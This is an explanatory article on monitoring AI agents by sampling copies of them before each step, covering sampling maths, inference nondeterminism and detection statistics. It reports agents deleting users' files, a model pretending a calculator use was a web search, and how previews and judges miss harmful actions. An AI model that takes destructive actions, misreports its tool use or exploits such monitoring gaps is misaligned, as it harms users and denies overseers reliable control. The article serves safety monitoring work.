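# Previewing an AI agent's next action by sampling from copies of it

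## What does it mean to preview an agent's next action?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It runs commands, edits files or calls other software, reads the results, and continues until it finishes the task. To preview its next action, a monitor makes several copies of the agent just before a step, has each copy produce the action it would take, and judges those actions without executing them. This gives the monitor a sample of what the agent might do next while there is still time to prevent it.

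Previewing an agent's next action is useful because some actions can't be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a working attack. Deletions accounted for 39% of those cases, and among the reports that showed whether the user could recover the data, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of it. These reports can't be used to estimate how often agents misuse files, because people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

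### How an agent takes a step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. A program around the model, called the harness, combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text. The model reads the text and produces an output. If the output is a tool call, such as a shell command that lists a directory, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the text and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces an ordinary message to the user, which ends the turn.

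The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output: instructions, past actions, tool results and its own notes. In Codex, each new prompt normally contains the previous one unchanged, with the latest events added at the end. The harness sends the full prompt with every request instead of relying on the server to store the session. This makes a copy of the agent easy to set up, because the context, the model and its settings are nearly everything the next output depends on, apart from chance. When the text grows too long for the model's context window, the most it can handle in one call, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, which Bolin calls compaction.

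Chance comes in because the model does not output an action directly. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the arithmetic. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting outside the model. A random-number generator then picks one token according to these probabilities, the token is added to the context, and the computation repeats for the next token. This process is called sampling. Once the output is complete, the harness parses it into an action.

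Hydari and Iqbal's toy example is a customer-support agent with four options, scored 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The probability of denial drops to 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at 2, with the model and context unchanged. A copy that ran at a lower temperature than the live agent would therefore make rare actions look rarer than they are. The example treats each action as one token, but a real command takes many, often after pages of reasoning, and one different token early on can lead to a different command.

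An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it would choose each possible action, given its context. Nobody can write a policy out in full, because even 20-token strings are too numerous to list. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 of them for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The practical way to learn about a policy is resampling, which means drawing the model's next output again from the same context, so that every draw comes from the same policy.

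Suppose a coding agent has to free disk space on a user's laptop. It has already tried two low-risk steps, emptying the trash and deleting temporary build files, but the disk is still almost full. Its context now includes both attempts and their results.

### Why last week's test says little about the next step

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that turn a context into scores, and in most agents they stay fixed during use. The policy still changes because it also depends on the context. An in-context learner is an agent whose policy changes as its context grows, while its weights stay the same.

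The idea has a precise form in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "in-context improvement" for performance that rises as task-related information accumulates in the context. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) describes the loop. The model samples an action A_t from its policy given the record so far, D_{t−1}, observes a reward R_t, and appends the pair, making the record D_t = (D_{t−1}, (A_t, R_t)). It then samples the next action from the policy given D_t. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) uses the same definition for a language model with frozen weights, where the record can be a plain-text transcript of each attempt and its reward. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) treats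 one test of whether an agent learns in this sense as decisive. The test keeps the current observation the same, changes the history before it, and checks whether the policy moves in the direction the new history implies.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to that swap. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks from four environments (a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database), in five different orders. They scored each task before the agent had any experience of it. One version of the agent started every task afresh, while others, with the same frozen weights, carried transcripts of earlier attempts in their context. Mean success was 28.8% for the version that started afresh and between 43.5% and 49.4% for the others, depending on which transcripts they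 kept.

The agent's habits changed along with its scores. With experience in its context, it almost stopped looking up the apps' documentation, which made sense because the transcripts already contained the answers. On the database tasks, it also became more likely to submit a repair without running test queries first, which was less sensible. On the last database task of one ordering, the fresh version queried the database first in all 16 attempts, while the experienced version did so in none of its 16. Neither version solved the task. The researchers chose this single task as an illustration, but the average over the five orderings moved in the same direction. A tester who had watched only the fresh version on this task would have wrongly expected the same model to check before submitting after 43 earlier tasks.

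*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) is more sceptical of such agents. It argues that they sample from a fixed conditional distribution, which becomes more accurate as context accumulates during an episode, and that they lose this gain when the context limit pushes out old observations. The objection changes little for a preview, because a fixed rule for turning contexts into probabilities still gives different probabilities for different contexts. Losing old observations even makes matters worse, because the policy can then shift when the context shrinks as well as when it grows. Zhong and colleagues trace 28 of their 290 reports at least partly to user instructions that dropped out of the context when the harness compacted a long session.

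A safety test that the agent passed last week sampled its policy in last week's contexts, so it is most informative about steps taken in similar contexts. It is least informative about exploratory actions, which the agent takes partly to find out what happens, because these tend to come when the familiar options have run out. The disk-cleaning agent may have passed a hundred tests in which its first, gentle attempt worked, but those tests are little evidence of what it will do when that attempt fails.

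OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met an obstacle and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. During limited internal use, it did things that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The account gives no failure rates, so it shows that evaluations can miss behaviors but not how often they do.

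### The preview, step by step

The live agent is the running instance whose actions take effect in the world. A forked copy is a second run of the same model, from the same context, whose output nobody carries out. A preview goes like this:

1. The monitor copies the live agent's context, whole, at the moment before its next step.
2. It starts k forked copies from that context, with the same model, tools and sampling settings, and each copy produces one candidate action.
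3. A judge, which may be a model, a fixed rule or a person, decides for each candidate whether it is harmful.
4. The monitor lets the live step proceed, changes it or stops it.

The copies in the first step need the whole conversation. If a monitor gives them a summary to save compute, it previews an agent that behaves somewhat differently. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) measured how much AI answers depend on the conversation before the last message. A compressed reconstruction of that conversation did better than the last message alone, but it still led to different behaviour from the full conversation in 30.8% of cases.

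In the example of the full laptop disk, suppose k is ten. Six copies list the largest files, three clear the package cache, and one deletes a directory of user data. Listing files only reads the disk, and a cleared cache takes some time to download again. The judge has to catch the deletion. One deletion in ten samples also gives a first rough estimate of one in ten for the harm rate, p, the probability that the agent's next action in this context is harmful.

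Previewing depends on the judge recognizing a harmful action. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unescaped tilde stands for the home directory in a shell. A judge who overlooks that mistake in one live command will also overlook it in ten copies. If the monitor responds in the fourth step by adding a warning to the live agent's context, the agent then acts from a new context, with a policy that the preview never sampled.

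There are three kinds of preview, which differ in how the live action relates to the copies:

- In an independent preview, the monitor samples and judges the copies, and the live agent then draws its own action afresh.
- In a committed preview, the live agent must carry out one of the actions that the monitor has already sampled and judged.
- In a same-seed preview, the copy uses the same random numbers as the live agent, in order to produce the same action.

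An independent preview estimates the probability that the agent's next action will be harmful. If the true harm rate is 10% and the monitor lets the step go ahead, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of doing harm, whatever the copies did. In a committed preview, the agent doesn't sample a new action. The monitor removes the deletion and the live agent runs one of the nine remaining actions, so it does harm only if the judge has passed a harmful action. The drawback is that the agent no longer acts on its full policy, because it can take only sampled actions that the judge approved.

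A same-seed preview is meant to show the action the agent will actually take. This can work in principle because, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, a model's output is fully determined once its weights, context, decoding settings, numerical environment and random-number generator state are fixed. Commercial model services rarely offer that much control, which limits exact reproduction. And if the same-seed copy lists files, the monitor cannot tell that a deletion was also possible under another seed.

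### Other ways to find out what an agent will do

Most of today's safeguards judge only the action that the agent proposes. Zhong and colleagues examined six harnesses for coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They found policies for built-in tools, filters that match the text of a shell command, sandboxes that restrict which files commands can access, and requests for the user's approval. At a harm rate of 10%, the disk-space agent would propose a harmless command nine times out of ten, and a check of this kind would rightly pass it. The tenth time, the agent would propose the deletion, and a good judge would block it. Sampling extra copies also shows what else the agent might have done from the same position. Researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their operators, have tested further sampling of suspicious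 actions and found that it can help, though the results depend on the setting. A one-step preview shares a weakness of single-action checks that OpenAI describes from its own experience. Every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve.

A forked copy of an agent previews the next action by producing the actual command. Asking the agent what it will do is simpler, but models seem to predict their own behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested twelve model configurations on nine evaluations of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Each model predicted its own rates under different conditions, and the correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Showing the model the exact test questions raised the correlation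 to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models also gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. These results concern rates over many situations, so they don't carry over directly to forecasts of a single step, but they give little reason to trust an agent that says it will only list files.

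Blandfort and Pawar's results also suggest that previewing a model's behaviour is of limited use when the preview runs in the wrong context. They ran the models on substitute scenarios written to resemble the real ones, and behaviour there had a correlation of only 0.14 with the measured behaviour. The exception was an evaluation of agentic misalignment, which covers things like blackmail and leaks, where the correlation was 0.56.

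A monitor could also train a separate predictor on the agent's past actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, fitted one to the open model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid world with a key and a locked door. The predictor picked the correct move out of four 29.2% of the time from the model's internal state before reasoning, and 45.2% of the time from the state after reasoning. Their aim was to understand why agents fail, so a predictor built for forecasting might well do better. Information from other models can also help. The best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's comparison was the average measured behaviour of other models, at 0.53. An agent that learns in context may no longer follow the policy that produced its past actions. A forked copy runs the same weights on the current context, so it doesn't need a record of past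 behaviour to learn from.

Developers already use the same basic operation before they release a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how they take de-identified conversations from earlier deployments, hold each one fixed up to a certain point, resample the candidate model's next response and audit it. They use the results to forecast misbehaviour rates, which they can later compare with what users encounter. A preview applies the operation to a single live context before the agent acts.

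## How closely does a copy reproduce the live agent?

A forked copy with the same weights, context and sampling settings as the live agent has the same policy, but it samples its action independently. If the probabilities for the agent with the full disk match the frequencies in the ten samples, it lists files with probability 0.6, clears the package cache with probability 0.3 and deletes user data with probability 0.1. One copy and the live agent then choose the same action with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so a single copy is wrong about the live action 54% of the time. In 9% of cases (0.9 × 0.1), the copy proposes something harmless and the live agent deletes the data.

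A more accurate copy can't fix this, because the copy in the example is already perfect. A same-seed preview also gives the copy the live agent's random numbers.

### Sharing the random numbers

Hydari and Iqbal explain why this should work. To sample a token, the software lays the probabilities of all tokens end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draws a number in that interval and picks the token whose stretch contains it. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the third covers the stretch from 0.3 to 0.6, so a draw of 0.45 picks it. Two runs with the same context and the same state of the random-number generator compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token. Both append that token, so their contexts stay equal and the same reasoning applies to every later token.

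The argument only works if equal contexts give exactly equal probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate it with two copies of a small model on an ordinary processor, where this condition is easy to meet. Commercial services run large models on graphics processors (GPUs) that handle many users' requests at once, and equal contexts often give different probabilities there.

### Why identical requests get different answers

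The failure is easiest to see at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Identical requests should then produce identical text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and wrote 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match all the way through less than 8% of the time.

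All the texts were the same for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these values with a limited number of significant digits, so every addition can lose a little precision, and the total depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4. In an extreme case, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 on an ordinary computer, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

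Thinking Machines Lab argues that in language models the order of addition changes mostly because the batch of requests changes, and not, as is commonly thought, because a GPU's cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. According to the lab, the same computation on the same batch gives the same bits every time. But a server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums. When the batch is small, the server may divide one long sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order in which the numbers are added. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

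The researchers fixed this by writing batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a low-level GPU program for an operation such as matrix multiplication, and a batch-invariant one adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

Hardware also affects how closely a copy matches the live agent. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Across the set-ups, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Both standard deviations fell to zero when the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit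 ones. In one example where two runs diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in the second. If a monitor ran its copies on spare hardware of a different type, this variation would affect the preview.

Agents usually run above temperature zero, where the same noise changes each token's chance of being picked. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four open models 50 times in each configuration on four types of GPU and recorded the token probabilities. Batch effects changed a probability noticeably when it was between about 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all when it was close to 0 or 1. This follows from the softmax formula, which converts scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, if a token's score changes by a small amount δ and the other scores stay the same, its probability p changes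 by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01δ when p is 0.01.

The differences between a copy and the live agent are mostly not a problem for an independent preview. If a harmful command depends on one unlikely token, that token is about as unlikely in the copy as in the live agent. Fu and colleagues also describe the differences as random fluctuations, so there is no obvious reason they would make the copies' actions safer or riskier.

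A same-seed preview is much more fragile because every token has to match. If noise moves the boundary between two tokens by 0.001, the shared random number falls between the old and new boundaries once in 1,000 draws, and the runs diverge. Suppose, for illustration, that they diverge once in 10,000 tokens on average. They would agree on a 50-token command 99.5% of the time, but on 5,000 tokens of reasoning only 61% of the time. A copy that starts after the agent has finished reasoning has far less text left to match.

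### What deterministic serving costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they use the same order of additions for every batch, even when another order would be faster. In Thinking Machines Lab's own speed test, a smaller model on one GPU took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones, and 42 seconds after the researchers improved one of them.

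The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, built a deterministic mode on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for the mode's two faster versions. In one test, which ran 50 trials of requests that shared the start of a long text, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for a single test case, while deterministic mode always produced one. The developers also replaced the standard token-sampling function, which isn't reproducible when requests share a batch. The replacement computes its random noise from a seed sent with each request, so the same input and seed give the same tokens at any temperature, as a same-seed preview requires. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and at launch it didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which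 send each token through only part of the network.

Determinism can slow a busy server much more. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed determinism forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports a loss of up to 74%. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested larger models spread over four GPUs. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times the normal time per token, and the deterministic mode of vLLM, another serving program, took 2.83 to 10.3 times.

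Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps many of the fast kernels but stops the batch from affecting which ones the server uses. After tuning for each level of load, it took 4% to 17% longer than normal. Seeded runs also replayed bit for bit when the other requests in the batch changed. If independent tests confirm these results, speed will no longer be a strong objection to same-seed previews.

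Even on a server configured to be deterministic, a copy may not get the same token scores as the live agent. The live agent writes its reasoning one token at a time, whereas a copy that starts after the reasoning may read the finished text all at once. The two computations are mathematically the same, but the server may use different kernels for them. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a model write a response, feeding the same text to a second server and comparing the token scores at 384 points, using two deterministic configurations each of vLLM and SGLang. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched at every point, and the fourth matched at only 3 points. With Gemma 3 4B, the best configuration matched at 192 points and the others at 5 or fewer.

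This test is strict, because scores that differ only in their last bits usually lead to the same token. Qin and colleagues also built a server, Vosti, that passed all their comparisons and has a formal proof of determinism, though it is slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang. Anyone relying on a same-seed preview should test the particular model and server, because the same mode can work for one model and fail for another.

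### How one token changes an action

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of a coding agent on the same task at temperature zero. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code" (Django is a framework for building websites). The first searched a single file and the second an entire directory. They got different results and solved the problem in different ways. The median first difference between runs came at token 32 at temperature zero, and at token 9 at the model's usual temperature of 0.6.

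Both of those actions were searches, so a judge looking for harm would treat them alike. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with more at stake, in which an agent writes a database query for records marked "active" in one run and for records marked "active" or "pending" in another. The queries are nearly identical, but if the agent is deleting the records it finds, the second query also deletes the pending ones.

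Different wording often still leads to the same result. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an ordinary SGLang server, the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. Results on maths problems can't establish how often batch noise turns a harmless command into a harmful one.

### Mismatches in the surrounding system

Even a deterministic server reproduces only the model's part of a step. The harness can also introduce differences, which Hydari and Iqbal list. It may put different retrieved documents or memories into the context, offer a different set of tools, or retry after a timeout. The provider may also update the model. Using the same seed doesn't prevent any of these differences. For instance, if the harness leaves a tool out of the copies' context, the copies are unlikely to propose a harmful action that needs it.

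*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study OpenAI researchers published in June 2026, provides the best evidence on how much such differences matter. The researchers picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and had the model awaiting release write the next reply, given the conversation up to that message (the prefix). A language-model grader checked each reply for 20 categories of behaviour, including hateful content and lying about tools. The researchers used the share of replies in each category as their forecast, then checked it after the release by running the same graders on real conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

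Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, errors are ratios, so a forecast of 10 for an actual rate of 20 is as large an error as a forecast of 100 for 200. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

The correlation makes the method look better than it is. For GPT-5.4, actual rates ranged from about 2 per 100,000 turns in the rarest category to 322 for fabricated facts, so a forecaster can get much of the correlation just by knowing which categories are common. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories than the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, but it did not score better on average. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the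 cases where a forecast is most useful.

The researchers also measured how much of the error came from the environment (the sampling software and tools around the model) and how much came from the prefixes. For the environment, they had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own deployment and compared the result with its real rates. The model and the kind of conversation were the same, so apart from chance, any gap had to come from the environment. For the prefixes, they kept the environment the same and compared GPT-5.4's replies to older conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment with its replies to conversations from its own. The biggest errors came mostly from the environment. If the environment had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

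A preview uses the live agent's own context, so it avoids the error from outdated prefixes as long as the monitor copies the whole context. Replacing recent conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024 raised the average error across releases from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But a preview doesn't avoid the error from the environment, which caused the worst misses.

The worst miss concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and acts as though it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess. The researchers attribute the miss mainly to the environment, and suspect that the main problem was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one in the live product. They say they have since fixed it.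 If a mismatch of this size affected the disk-cleaning agent, the copies would delete user data about once in 200 samples while the live agent did so once in ten, so seeing ten harmless copies would provide almost no reassurance.

The study forecasts average rates over many conversations, not one agent's next action. A rate of 35.2 per 100,000 could mean that every turn carries a 0.035% risk, or that about one turn in 2,800 is certain to go wrong and the rest are safe. The average is the same in both cases, but a monitor judging a single step needs the risk of that particular step. Errors can also cancel in an average if copies misbehave too rarely in some contexts and too often in others. These forecasts covered chat conversations. For coding agents, the researchers had to add a tool simulator, a program that generates fake responses to tool calls.

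### Which errors affect which preview

| Source of error | Independent preview | Committed preview | Same-seed preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The live agent draws separately | The live action may differ from every copy's | No effect, since the live agent runs a judged action | No effect while the runs match |
| Numerical noise | Small random error in the estimated harm rate | Slightly different candidates | One changed token can end the match |
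| Different context, settings or serving software | Biased harm rate | Unusual or missing candidates | The match probably fails early |
| Files or data change after the judgement | The judgement may be out of date | The judgement may be out of date | The judgement may be out of date |

The last row applies to any check made before an action. A command's effect depends partly on the state of the computer, so clearing a folder may be harmless when the judge reads the command but harmful a minute later, if the user has since moved a document there. The second-to-last row includes any cue that lets a copy recognise that it is a copy.

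An independent preview can tolerate numerical noise, so bit-for-bit determinism is probably not worth a large slowdown. It is better to run the copies on the same serving software as the live agent, with the same settings and tools. A committed preview tolerates even larger mismatches, because the judge has read whichever action the agent carries out, though poorly matched copies may give the agent worse actions to choose from.

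A same-seed preview works only if everything matches, and it adds little for a single step. It shows the command that the live agent is about to propose, but the harness can get the same information by holding the live agent's tool call until the judge has read it.

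## How many copies must be sampled to catch a dangerous action?

If the copies match the live agent, each one proposes a harmful action with probability p, the agent's own harm rate, and something harmless with probability 1 − p. The copies draw independently, so all k of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one copy is harmful is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Harm rate p | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
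|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Ten copies miss a one-in-ten action 35% of the time. If each copy has probability p of taking the action, the monitor needs k = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) copies, rounded up, to detect it with probability c. For 95% detection, that is 29 copies at p = 0.1, 299 at p = 0.01 and 2,995 at p = 0.001.

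### What a clean preview rules out

Even if all ten copies of the disk-cleaning agent propose something harmless, the harm rate could still be well above zero. A plausible upper limit is the rate p at which k copies would all propose harmless actions only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^k = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is roughly 3/k because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For ten copies, the shortcut gives 30% and the exact formula 25.9%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 copies, all proposing harmless actions.

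The limit means that if the harm rate were any higher, a clean preview would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the harm rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on how common dangerous steps are. If one step in 100 had a harm rate of 10% and the others had none, a step with ten clean copies would have only a 0.35% chance of being dangerous. But a monitor has to learn how common dangerous steps are from similar contexts, and there may be few of those when an agent is trying something new.

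When some of the sampled actions are harmful, an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives lower and upper limits on the harm rate. The upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number of harmful samples or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. One deletion in ten samples gives an interval from 0.25% to 44.5%, while ten deletions in 100 samples give 4.9% to 17.6%.

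### The harm that gets past a clean preview

In an independent preview, harm gets through if all k copies are harmless and the live action is harmful, which has probability

p(1 − p)^k

For the disk-cleaning agent with ten copies, the chance that the preview shows no harmful action but the live action is harmful is 0.1 × 0.9^10, or about 3.5%, compared with 10% without a preview. After a clean preview, the live action is still harmful 10% of the time. The preview reduces the overall risk only by stopping the step in the 65% of cases where at least one copy acts harmfully.

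The remaining risk is small when p is high, because the copies nearly always reveal the danger, and also when p is low, because the live agent rarely does harm. The risk peaks at p = 1/(k + 1), where its derivative with respect to p, (1 − p)^(k−1) × (1 − (k + 1)p), equals zero. With ten copies, the peak is 3.5% at p = 1/11, so the disk-cleaning agent is very close to the worst point. With 100 copies, the peak falls to 0.37%. The remaining risk cannot exceed these maximums at any harm rate, which matters if an agent can choose its own rate.

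Small risks also add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of harm, an agent without a preview does harm in 39.5% of tasks. If a monitor samples ten copies before each step and ends the task at the first harmful sample, the agent does harm in 8.6%. Each step then involves eleven draws, ten by copies and one by the live agent, and the first harmful draw is about equally likely to be any of them, so the live agent's comes first roughly one time in eleven. However, the monitor also ends 91% of the tasks early.

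A committed preview removes this gap because the agent carries out one of the sampled actions instead of drawing a new one. If the judge never makes a mistake, the remaining risk is zero for any harm rate and any number of copies. Sampling more copies then makes it more likely that the agent has at least one acceptable action to carry out. At a harm rate of p = 0.1, two copies provide one 99% of the time.

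### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the judge approves all harmless actions and 20% of harmful ones. In a committed preview of the disk-cleaning agent, 90% of candidates are harmless and 2% are harmful but approved. If the agent picks at random among the approved candidates, it does harm with probability 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%. Drawing more copies doesn't lower this probability. If the same judge checked only the live agent's one proposed command, it would let harm through 2% of the time. A committed preview is therefore no safer than an ordinary check by the same judge, but it gives the agent an alternative when the judge rejects a command.

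In an independent preview, drawing more copies helps if the judge's misses are independent of each other. Each copy then has an 8% chance of containing a deletion that the judge flags, so the monitor raises the alarm 57% of the time with ten copies and almost always with 100. But if the 20% that the judge misses are dangers it never detects, such as the unescaped tilde, detection can't rise above 80% however many copies the monitor draws.

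Sampling more copies also produces more false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and the monitor stops at any flag, a ten-copy preview stops 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of harmless steps. A 50-step task involves 500 judgements, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.3%. To keep that chance at 5%, the judge could flag only about one harmless action in 10,000.

The monitor could instead require two flags before it stops a step. This reduces false stops to 0.4% of steps and 19% of 50-step tasks, but the disk-cleaning agent's copies propose two or more deletions in only 26% of previews. The calculation again assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge that wrongly flags a harmless command will probably flag it in every copy that proposes it, so fewer steps trigger a false alarm, but a second flag on the same command adds little evidence.

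False alarms matter most when the harm rate is low. At p = 0.001 and a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 9% of flags point to a real danger, even if the judge never misses one. False alarms also complicate a result from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Llama 3.1 8B, an automated judge rated a single answer at temperature zero harmful for 1.6% of requests, but it rated at least one of the 10,000 sampled answers harmful for 74% of requests. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. The result is good evidence that a few samples can miss harmful behaviour,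 but the 74% figure depends heavily on the judge's accuracy.

### Stopping early

If one harmful sample is enough for a monitor to stop the step, it can sample copies one at a time and quit at the first harmful one. With a limit of 29 copies, it samples about 9.5 on average at p = 0.1 and only two at p = 0.5. On a harmless step it always samples all 29. Since most steps are harmless, this method may only slightly reduce the total number of copies sampled.

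To save samples on harmless steps as well, the monitor can use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses, such as a dangerous harm rate of 10% and a tolerable one of 1%. The monitor tracks how many times more likely the samples are under the dangerous rate than under the tolerable one. This ratio starts at 1. A harmful sample multiplies it by 0.1/0.01 = 10, and a harmless one multiplies it by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. For error rates of roughly 5% each way, the monitor stops the step when the ratio reaches 19 and lets it proceed when the ratio falls to 1/19. It therefore stops the step after two samples if both are harmful, and lets it proceed after 31 if all are harmless.

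The thresholds account for repeated checking. A monitor that instead computed an ordinary 95% interval after every sample, and stopped as soon as the interval looked acceptable, would be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each check is another opportunity to get a reassuring result by chance. Drawing copies one by one takes longer than drawing them all at once, so small batches may be a sensible compromise.

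### Copying the agent before or after it reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. The fork point, where the copies start in the context, can come before or after this reasoning. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent decides in 20% of its reasoning chains that old user folders are expendable, and then deletes user data in half of those cases. In the other 80%, it never deletes user data. Copies that start before the reasoning have a harm rate of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Copies that start after the live agent's reasoning have a harm rate of 0.5 if it decided the folders were expendable, and 0 otherwise.

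Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define the general quantity for a model's final answers. Applied to harmful actions, with r for the reasoning so far and s for the reasoning still to come, it is

q(r) = Σ_s P(s | context, r) × P(harmful | context, r, s)

The harm rate at a fork point is an average over all the ways the reasoning could continue. At the start, r is empty, so q equals p.

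The later fork makes an independent preview much safer in this example. On the dangerous chains, ten copies all miss the deletion with probability 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. The probability that a deletion gets past the preview is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5^10, or about 0.01%, compared with 3.5% for ten copies from the earlier fork. The later fork helps because the reasoning has already settled part of the decision. If every chain led to the same 10% chance of deletion, the later fork would be no safer than the earlier one.

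However, the monitor can't learn about the dangerous 20% of chains from copies that start after a harmless one. If it discards the step and has the agent reason again, the agent may write one of those dangerous chains. The earlier fork is better for learning about the agent's policy in this context, and the later one is better for judging the agent's next step.

Researchers can measure how much a real agent's reasoning determines the outcome. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the disk-cleaning agent. Of this, 0.04 comes from differences between reasoning chains and 0.05 from chance that remains after a chain is complete, so the reasoning accounts for 44% of the variance.

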